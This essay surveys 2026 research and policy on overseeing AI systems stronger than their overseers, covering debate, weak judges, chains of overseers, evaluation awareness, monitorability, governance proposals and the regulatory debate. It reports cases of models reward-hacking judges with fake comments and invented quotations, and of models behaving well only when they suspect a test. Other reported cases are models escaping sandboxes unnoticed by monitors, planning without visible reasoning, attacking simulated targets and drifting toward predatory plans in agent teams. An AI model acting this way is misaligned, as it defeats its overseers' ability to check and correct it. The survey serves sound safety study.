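Debate did not consistently help weaker AI judges. When judges began without an assigned belief, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8 to 90.4 percent but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. Letting judges discuss a case did not reliably help either. In panels of copies of one model, a judge in the minority gave up a correct answer more often than a wrong one. Panels of different models did not have this problem.

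In earlier experiments, debaters often had information that the judge lacked. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had two models argue about a story that the judges could not read. Human judges answered 88 percent of questions correctly and model judges 76 percent, compared with 60 and 48 percent without help. But a debater can help such a judge just by quoting the story. The same year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues found that when the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate was not consistently better than letting the judge answer alone.

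Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, offer an explanation for these mixed results. They tested five pairs of models on programming problems and visual puzzles. The stronger model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. Debate improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three pairs and made no clear difference in the other two. In one of those three pairs, the stronger model could solve 62.5 percent of the puzzles alone, while its judge could solve 12.5 percent.

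In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the criticism instead of just summarising it. Neither was true of the other two pairs. These differences could explain the results, but five pairs are too few to establish that. Almost all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

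Weak judges may do better when models cooperate than when they debate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compared debate with a format in which two models work through their disagreement step by step. The weakest judges did 6.3 percent better on average with the cooperative format, while stronger ones did about 3 percent worse.

Debaters can also win people over with rhetoric. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people read debates about short detective stories, in which each side accused a different suspect. They rewrote one side's speeches to add jargon, extra length or logical fallacies, or to emphasise the first facts presented. On average, this shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards that side, whether it accused the culprit or an innocent person. They kept only speeches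 that had swayed at least one AI judge, so tricks chosen at random would probably have had less effect. However, training debaters to win also selects for effective tricks.

### Training against a weaker judge

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested what happens when a model trains for a long time against a weaker judge. Reward hacking means learning to get high scores without doing the task better, and RLAIF is reinforcement learning in which another AI model gives the scores. The team trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics problems, and a smaller model scored its solutions without seeing the correct answers.

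Without a debate, the model learned to fool the judge. Before training was a third complete, it was adding comments written as if by the judge about 90 percent of the time. Its scores kept rising while its accuracy fell. In the debate version, the same model played both solver and critic, and the critic earned whatever share of the reward the solver lost. The judge could then tell right answers from wrong ones for much longer.

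Accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent with debate and 72.6 percent without it. A model trained on the correct answers reached 77.3 percent, so debate recovered (74.7 − 72.6)/(77.3 − 72.6), or about 45 percent, of the gap. Accuracy also stayed near its peak, which was the more useful result. Developers would not know when to stop training on a task with no answer key, so a method whose results soon decline would be of little use.

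In early trials of the debate, the critic won nearly every time by writing at great length, so the researchers limited it to between 50 and 150 words. They think hacking the judge is "probably the default result" of debate training without such limits. With an even weaker judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution, and the judge often believed them. In a separate experiment on easier problems, also in 2026, Wells and colleagues found that the solver became more accurate but the critic learned to mislead the judge with false objections.

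It is not clear whether such failures depend on the capability gap or on how good the judge is. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small models on school mathematics with 12 combinations of model and judge. One judge was about six times as large as the model it scored, and another about five times as large. The model fooled the first judge about 3.5 times sooner despite that judge's bigger size advantage, apparently because it was a worse judge to begin with.

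Even the better judge accepted a solution that added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31. Across the twelve combinations, models fooled less accurate judges more thoroughly. There were too few combinations to separate the two explanations formally, and only one had a judge smaller than the model. The study therefore provides little evidence about overseers much weaker than the models they oversee.

### Rating overseers and the systems they oversee

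Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how success changes with the gap. They adapted Elo ratings, which predict the results of chess games from the difference between two players' ratings. If the overseer has rating G and the system has rating H, the overseer wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

Equal ratings give 50 percent. An overseer 400 points behind wins one time in eleven, or about 9 percent.

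In each of four games, Engels and colleagues gave every model one rating as an overseer and another as an opponent trying to defeat oversight. They compared these with a general rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on models' answers. They expected skill at a game to stay flat until a model was capable enough to play, then rise steadily and level off once the model had mastered it. The results followed this pattern in a simple counting game with a known best strategy.

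| Game | Overseer's task | Who gains from greater general ability | Estimated success at a general gap of 400 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five players must identify a secret killer among them through discussion | Both sides, the overseers more | 13.5% |
| Debate | Choose between two answers after an argument | The judge but not the debaters | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a hidden fault in a program | Both sides, the attacker more | 10.0% |
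| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping from an imaginary company | The overseer but hardly the AI | 9.4% |

Debate's estimated success rate is much higher than the other games', but a judge who tossed a coin would succeed half the time. Engels and colleagues calculated all the percentages from lines fitted to the ratings, assuming the best number of overseers in a chain, rather than measuring success rates directly. The models' general ratings ranged from 1103 to 1377, a gap of only 274 points, so the estimates for a gap of 400 require extending the lines beyond the data.

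The games are also only loosely related to real oversight. In Wargames, a third model narrated the story and decided whether the AI had escaped. In 12 percent of the stories, the AI tried to manipulate the same invented scientist, Dr Anya Sharma. In Backdoor Code, more capable models produced more faults that worked, but these were no harder to notice than those from weaker models. The lines might therefore look quite different for models that had learned to hide faults well.

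### Chains of overseers

If the gap in capability is too wide for one overseer, people could try to divide it by using a model they trust to oversee a slightly stronger one, then using that model to oversee the next. Under the test for a solution set out at the start, an overseer may have strong allies only if it controls them. Such a chain is an attempt to meet this condition in small steps.

Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. Every step has to succeed, so they multiply the probabilities. Suppose the final system is 800 points above the first overseer in general ability, and the game gives an overseer a 400-point advantage over an equally able opponent. With a single step, the overseer is effectively 400 points behind and succeeds 9 percent of the time. With four steps of 200 points, each overseer is effectively 200 points ahead and succeeds 76 percent of the time,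 so the chance that all four succeed is 0.76⁴, or about 33 percent.

| Steps | Chance that each step succeeds | Chance that the whole chain succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 76% | 33% |
| 10 | 86% | 23% |

Four steps are best in this example. More steps make each one easier but add more chances to fail, and even the four-step chain fails two times in three. If overseers had no advantage in the game, a single step would be best, but it would succeed only about one percent of the time.

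In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, the best number of oversight steps grew with the capability gap between the overseer and the final system. In Backdoor Code, two steps were best over a limited range of gaps, and one step was best beyond it. In all four games, oversight was generally less likely to succeed as the final system grew stronger.

In their chess experiment, Burns and colleagues used a chain of models, each training the next larger one. This worked better than having the smallest model train the largest directly. The same method helped only slightly on the language questions and not at all in predicting people's preferences.

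The calculation assumes that each step is a separate game and that people can trust any model that passes. In practice, people might not notice a failure. A model that deceived its overseer would then oversee the next model, and could let that model pass or train it to have the same aims.

### Models that behave well because of the test

An honest model and one trying to gain its developers' trust have the same reason to do well in a test. If a model passes 1,000 out of 1,000 tests, and the tests are a fair sample of the situations it will meet in use, its developers can be about 95 percent confident that it fails less than 0.3 percent of the time. But a model that can recognise a test and misbehaves only when it detects no monitoring will also pass all 1,000, and its developers can't use the result to predict what it will do later. Volkswagen's cars passed their laboratory tests in the same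 way. More capable models may also be better at recognising tests, so passing them could become weaker evidence of good behaviour as the gap between models and their overseers widens.

Researchers can tell a model to misbehave and see whether oversight still works. Kenton and colleagues instructed the solver to give wrong answers, but training soon taught it to ignore the instruction. At first it sometimes revealed the instruction, and one solution included the words "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". The solver dropped the instruction because doing so earned more reward. A model with hidden aims of its own, by contrast, could give correct answers throughout training and keep those aims. Researchers can also deliberately train hidden aims into a model, which Kenton and colleagues left to future work, but this tests only the kinds of deception researchers have thought of.

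If a model hid some of its ability, the measure that Burns and colleagues used would overstate how much of that ability the weak teacher had drawn out. In the earlier example, the student recovered 0.75 of the gap to a ceiling of 80 percent, the large model's score after training on correct answers. If the model could have scored 95 percent but held back, the true share would be (75 − 60)/(95 − 60), or 0.43.

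Debate has a similar weakness if the two debaters cooperate. Engels and colleagues point out that advanced models might do this to deceive the judge, which their experiment did not test. Researchers would notice false answers to questions in their answer key, so the debaters could argue honestly about those and mislead the judge only on questions nobody could check.

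## How frontier AI is overseen in 2026

AI companies keep releasing more capable models while researchers are still testing debate and other methods of scalable oversight. To oversee frontier models, the most capable AI systems of the time, companies rely on written rules for behaviour, tests before release and monitoring afterwards. Government institutes also run some tests, and a few laws require companies to assess risks or report accidents.

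### OpenAI's written rules

OpenAI publishes a Model Spec that describes how it wants its models to behave. In October 2026 it reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company made the change because more capable models take more consequential actions and meet situations that their instructions do not cover, so they need to understand what people intend as well as what they literally ask for.

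The values apply within a chain of command. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that OpenAI sets the outer limits, developers who build products on a model direct it within those limits, and users direct it within the limits set by both. For example, a bank could restrict its chatbot to questions about banking, and a customer could not lift that restriction.

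In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new version with the old one. He quotes a passage on two opposite dangers. A model that follows its instructions too literally fails in cases nobody anticipated, while one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces that person's judgement with its own. OpenAI wants the model to raise a concern and leave the decision to the person. If a user asks for help with an angry email, the model can mention that the user may regret sending it, but should not act as if the user had already changed their mind. Under the same rule, Yampolskiy's self-driving car would pull over somewhere safe and ask whether the passenger wanted a rest stop.

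Other rules require models to support attempts to oversee, correct or shut them down, and to report signs that they or their overseers have gone wrong. Models may not evade a restriction by delegating the forbidden task. They must treat the side effects of their actions as real, even if the task looks like a simulation or a test, unless someone explicitly tells them otherwise. But OpenAI lets users override its broader principle on limiting side effects, which Mowshowitz regretted. He also thought many of the new examples had obvious answers and would not teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

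These rules describe how OpenAI wants its models to behave, but training may not produce that behavior. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), OpenAI says its current models do not yet fully meet the new Spec and that it is exploring new training methods. Developers therefore have to test how a model actually behaves.

### Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos 5.2

When Anthropic releases a model, it publishes a system card, a document that describes the model's tests and their results. The November 2026 card covers Claude Mythos 5.2 and Claude Fable 5.2, which are the same model except that Mythos has looser safeguards, mainly in biology and cybersecurity.

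Some of the tests measure ability, and Anthropic uses thresholds to decide whether each new model is dangerous enough to need stronger precautions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, describes an exercise in which 32 people worked on scientific problems with help from Mythos 5.2. Of these, 27 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without it. Graders estimated that reproducing the results without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for results achieved with the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. None of the participants' reports scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its higher biology threshold. Mowshowitz agreed, but complained that nobody outside the company could tell what result would have crossed it.

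He disagreed with Anthropic's decision on another threshold, which covers dangers from autonomous AI. He cited an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI models, that AI had made Anthropic's AI research about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly up to three times as fast.

Other tests measure how a model tends to behave. In one, Anthropic put models in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated computing environment) and recorded how often they used files or passwords from outside it. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1 percent of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3 percent and the earlier Mythos 5 in 39 percent. Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Mythos 5.2 as low.

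Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, explains how the company reaches such a rating. It argues that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour in general would very likely have been noticed. If a model did have such misalignment, Anthropic thinks other safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. The low rating therefore depends heavily on the first claim, which is based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, an analysis of how the company trained the models, and tests of their behaviour.

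If the chance of hidden misalignment were 1 percent and the other safeguards failed 40 percent of the time, the risk of catastrophe would be 0.4 percent. If the tests were less reliable than the company thought, and the chance of hidden misalignment were 5 percent, the risk would be 2 percent. The tests could be less reliable if models recognise them more often than Anthropic believes, a possibility the report lists among its limitations.

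Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this part of the report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relying only on Anthropic's internal version of it. Anthropic could veto their review or redact any part of it, but made no redactions. They expected later reviews to have different terms because Anthropic had since announced a new policy on independent evaluators. The risk report also includes a review by Claude, which is the kind of system under review.

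### When a model suspects a test

AI models sometimes show openly that they know they are being tested. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, described models that searched their computers for files with names like "grader.py" and reasoned about what would satisfy the grader. He said that evaluation awareness had risen from 1 or 2 percent in one 2025 model to 20.6 percent in some experimental ones.

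Models often don't say so when they suspect they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, found that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80 percent of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3 percent of interactions. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* gives the figures for the model's predecessor as 72 and 11 percent.

In December 2026, AISI reported a still higher rate for a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, which considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). Anthropic's own, narrower measure gave 43 percent, up from 36 percent for Opus 5.5. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity, and counted only transcripts in which awareness of a test appeared to influence a substantive choice (cheema, *Anthropic should measure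 the effect of evaluation awareness*, 2026).

This weakens the evidence from the 3.1 percent figure. Suppose a model misbehaves only when it does not suspect a test, and misbehaves in 3.1 percent of all tests. If it suspects 43 percent of the tests, it must misbehave in 3.1/57, or about 5 percent, of the rest. If it suspects 96 percent, that rises to 3.1/4, or about 78 percent. These percentages come from different tests, so the result is not an estimate of how Mythos 5.2 behaves in use. But a model that suspects almost every test could rarely misbehave in tests and still misbehave often when it suspects nothing.

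A model's suspicion that it is being tested would matter less if it were equally common outside tests. A model that thought it might be under test in 96 percent of its real work would have little reason to treat that work differently from a test. Volkswagen's software could cheat because it could tell the laboratory from the road. Overseers therefore need to know how often a model suspects a test during ordinary use, and whether it acts on the suspicion. cheema found that Anthropic gave almost no estimate of how this awareness had changed the behaviour of Mythos 5.2, in either direction.

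Researchers can study how recognizing a test affects a model's behavior by finding the internal activity that accompanies this recognition, then weakening or strengthening it. Hobbhahn reported that models did more covert harm when researchers removed this awareness of being tested and less when they added it. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside testers need access to models' internal workings to run these experiments. Without that access, governments may soon be unable to verify companies' claims about loss of control.

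But awareness of being tested can also make a model behave worse. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that during tests in the summer of 2026, AI agents at several organisations took actions their operators had not intended. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated one such test in simulations. Mythos 5 often argued, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were not real. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise testers to take bad behaviour seriously even when a model thinks it is in a simulation.

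Newer models misbehaved less often than Mythos 5 in such tests. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this is because training improved or because the models knew they were being tested. Either would produce the same low rates of misbehaviour, so more tests of the same kind cannot settle the question.

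### What monitors can see

If tests before release cannot show how a model will behave, overseers have more reason to monitor it in use. The monitor is often another AI model that reads an agent's actions and the reasoning the agent writes while planning them, and it can block an action before it does harm. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected in May.

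One of these properties is that models have needed to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems. A Chinese summary of AISI's findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student competitor about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. Earlier models could do this only with problems that would take about six minutes. A monitor has less to read when a model can plan this much without writing anything down.

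Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when researchers tell them to. This is still difficult for them over tens of thousands of words, and AISI did not measure how often they do it without being told to.

In another experiment, researchers asked models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor read only their actions. Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards off, refused in 64 percent of runs. When it tried to escape from the weakest sandbox, it succeeded without raising an alarm 45 percent of the time, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. If it refused equally often in every sandbox, out of 100 runs in the weakest one it would refuse 64, fail or raise an alarm in about 20 and escape unnoticed in about 16. The model's refusals, a form of alignment, thus provided most of the protection, and the sandbox and monitor provided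 the rest. But the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps.

### Six arrangements compared

AISI can publish such findings, but in early 2026 it had no legal power to require changes to a model or block its release. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, notes that companies give the institute access to unreleased models voluntarily and can withdraw it. In the United States, California's SB 53 requires companies to report serious incidents involving frontier models but does not let the state stop a release. The EU's AI Act is much broader and allows authorities to withdraw systems that break the rules, but it relies heavily on companies to assess themselves. By early 2025, only three of the 27 member states had named both national authorities the Act requires.

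Rost assessed these and other arrangements by the six criteria from his study of cognitive comparability. He asked one question for each criterion, such as whether anyone outside the system has enough authority to correct or halt it, and rated each arrangement as strong, adequate, strained or failing. The arrangements appear below in order of the capability gap, as Rost judged it:

| Arrangement | Legitimacy | Accountability | Corrigibility | Non-domination | Subsidiarity | Resilience |
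|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programs that advise judges on sentences | Strained | Strained | Adequate | Strained | Adequate | Adequate |
| US regulation of medical devices with AI | Adequate | Strong | Strong | Adequate | Adequate | Strained |
| AI Act (EU) | Strained | Strained | Adequate | Strained | Adequate | Adequate |
| International nuclear inspections | Adequate | Strong | Strained | Strained | Strong | Adequate |
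| AISI | Strained | Adequate | Failing | Strained | Adequate | Strained |
| AI companies' voluntary commitments | Failing | Failing | Strained | Failing | Strained | Failing |

The table includes nuclear inspections because people often propose them as a model for overseeing AI, so they don't really fit its order. Inspectors can count centrifuges and measure traces of uranium without being as capable as the engineers who built the plant. Tests of an AI model can show that it has an ability, but cannot prove that it lacks one.

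The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, did best. It can recall a device and approve in advance a range of changes that the maker may introduce without a new review. Rost thinks a similar rule could work for frontier AI, where the regulator would have to review any change outside the approved range. But a system that could disguise its abilities might appear to stay within the range.

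Without the nuclear case, the rows contain 3, 1, 3, 4 and 6 strained or failing ratings, from top to bottom. This is roughly the pattern one would expect if a wider capability gap made oversight harder. However, the voluntary commitments combine the most capable systems with the weakest institution, while the FDA has regulated since 1906. Rost acknowledges that ordering the cases by the maturity of their institutions would fit about as well, and that the two explanations cannot be separated using this sample.

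The table shows that institutions matter. AISI and the voluntary commitments deal with the same kind of models, but AISI rates higher on five of the six criteria. It rates lower on corrigibility because the companies, unlike AISI, can change their own models. The table has no example of a strong institution overseeing a frontier model, so it can't show how far good design can compensate for a wide capability gap.

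Rost also suggests that a capability gap harms legitimacy and non-domination most, because both require people to understand what a system is doing, whereas a regulator can order a shutdown without understanding the system. Non-domination is rated strained or failing in five of the six rows, legitimacy in four, and accountability, corrigibility and resilience in three each. These differences are small, and one person made all the ratings, as Rost points out. The idea is plausible for current systems, but a shutdown order works only if the system cannot prevent the shutdown.

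His distinction between kinds of secrecy is more useful. A court could learn how a sentencing program works by ordering its maker to disclose the method. But disclosure is not enough if the system changes its behaviour when someone examines it, or if the disclosing company also writes the standards and judges the results.

### Rules for groups of AI agents

Some researchers want to rely less on correcting each model and more on institutions that govern AI systems as laws and markets govern people. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai et al., 2026) argues that training cannot guarantee a model's goals. It cites an experiment in which an AI system was trained on a video game where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the system skilfully avoided the obstacles, ran to the right-hand end and ignored the coin. It had learned to run right because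 that had always led to the coin.

They add that a model with a goal of its own may ignore safety rules that get in its way, and that agents which behave well separately may behave badly together. For instance, agents that set prices for competing shops can each do their job and still learn to keep prices high, without anyone telling them to collude.

They propose a "governance graph", a formal map of who may take which action, what others can observe, the penalties for violations, and how people or other agents record and review the evidence. Developers would still train models to behave well, but the graph would add monitoring while agents work and make compliance their best option.

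As with firms that cheat, the penalty has to rise as detection becomes less likely. Pierucci and colleagues recognise that agents can signal to each other secretly, for example through patterns in their prices. This makes monitoring the hardest part of their design.

A fine also deters an agent only if the agent acts to avoid it. Developers could train agents to avoid fines, but the fines would then depend on the training they were meant to back up. Taking away an agent's access to tools or computing power works regardless of its goals, but only if the enforcer can overpower the agent. If the enforcers are other AI agents, people have to control them too.

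*Alignment as Institutional Design* (Chai, 2026) proposes building the institution inside a single AI system. It compares current training to a city without property rights or traffic laws, where police must supervise every encounter. In a city with good laws, most people cooperate without supervision because conflict would leave them worse off. The equivalent in an AI system would be separate modules for exploration, reasoning, knowledge, rules and adaptation that compete for computing resources, with more going to those that contribute more. People would decide which modules exist, set the terms of competition and monitor the results.

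Chai argues that clear boundaries would make it possible to trace a failure to one module, much as property rights show who is responsible for a piece of land. Chai accepts that no institution guarantees good behaviour and hopes only to make misalignment costly, detectable and correctable.

The weak point is how the system measures a module's contribution. If people rate the final answers, modules that make the answers convincing will gain resources whether or not the answers are true. Chai makes the same criticism of training on human ratings, and competition between modules does not remove the specification gap. Overseers also may not recognise wrongdoing by a more capable system, whereas the police in Chai's city can recognise a burglary.

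### Aligned agents that behave worse together

An experiment published by Anthropic in 2026 bears on both proposals. In *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues gave the same tasks to single agents and to teams of agents with different roles. In ten tasks, an AI consultancy advised a client whose most profitable option would harm people. In two others, a team wrote software that had to balance a business goal with an ethical one, such as increasing views of news articles and reducing misinformation.

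On all twelve tasks, the teams scored higher on the business goal and lower on ethics than single agents did. One of the widest gaps was on a task in which a bank wanted to earn more from consumer loans. A single agent running Claude Opus 4.1 refused to target the most profitable customers because that would be predatory lending, and suggested programmes to improve customers' finances instead. On a scale from 0 to 1, it scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics. A team of agents running the same model planned to find customers through low-income postcodes and offer them 18-month loans with automatic refinancing. It scored 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics.

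This could happen without any agent being badly aligned. The teams divided the work. Agents that searched the web or calculated profits concentrated on their own part, and usually only one agent considered the whole problem. Some agents raised ethical concerns by email, but others ignored the messages or left the senders out of later conversations.

These results support the claim by Pierucci and colleagues that testing agents one at a time is not enough, but they give less support to institutions as a remedy. Shen and colleagues tried flat, hierarchical, hub-and-spoke and random structures, and found that structure had little effect. The choice of model mattered much more. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had tested specifically for safety as an agent, showed a much smaller difference in ethics between teams and individuals. Better training of individual models therefore seems to have helped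 more than rearranging the team.

But none of these structures gave an agent the power to punish others or veto a plan, so the experiment did not test a governance graph. It is also only a loose test of Chai's design, whose modules belong to one system and do not exchange emails. It does suggest a danger in that design: specialised modules can each do well by their own measure while none of them works toward the system's overall aim. A rules module would help only if the other modules could not ignore it the way the agents ignored their colleagues' emails.

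### Slowing AI down or preparing for it

Pre-release tests examine one model at a time, but the takeover Paul Christiano described in the 2026 Hinton Lectures concerns the position of AI systems in society as a whole. A series of releases that each passed its tests could still lead to a point where people can no longer stop these systems, and nobody currently has the job of measuring how close that point is.

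Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants governments to slow the most advanced AI development, but he opposes a general pause. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes laws that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies and let governments block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

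This plan would create the case missing from Rost's table, a powerful regulator of frontier models. The waiting period addresses the gap in speed between AI development and oversight. If AI already makes research at Anthropic almost twice as fast, as METR estimates, a stronger model could help build its successor before anyone had finished examining it. But three months of testing may be little better than one month if the model recognises the tests. The time would be most useful for studying how the model behaves when it does not suspect a test.

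OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk supported Amodei's September call for a slowdown, according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. Large companies can afford evaluators and delays more easily than small ones. That is a reason to keep the companies from writing the rules, but it does not show that the risks are small.

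Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan put more weight on how society adapts. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they accept that AI is transformative and that its abilities will keep improving quickly, but expect the speed of human and organisational change to determine how soon it affects the world. A hospital, for example, has to retrain staff, change its procedures and settle who is liable before it can hand decisions over to a new model. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable results and on open-ended tasks.

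Kapoor and colleagues recommend institutional reform and call societal resilience the most neglected defence. A resilient society can withstand failures and recover from them. For example, its hospitals can still treat patients after an attack shuts down their computers. Resilience still helps if a model passed its pre-release tests by deceiving its evaluators or detecting that it was being tested, and it also protects against misuse by people.

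Kapoor and colleagues disagree with Amodei partly about where change happens first. Hospitals and ministries may take years to reorganise around AI, but AI companies can use a new model in their own research as soon as they have trained it. Kapoor and colleagues take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming that it will end in superintelligence. Institutions have more time to learn from failures and become more resilient if it does not. But if superintelligence arrives and people permanently lose the power to correct AI systems, the ability to recover from ordinary failures will not restore that power.
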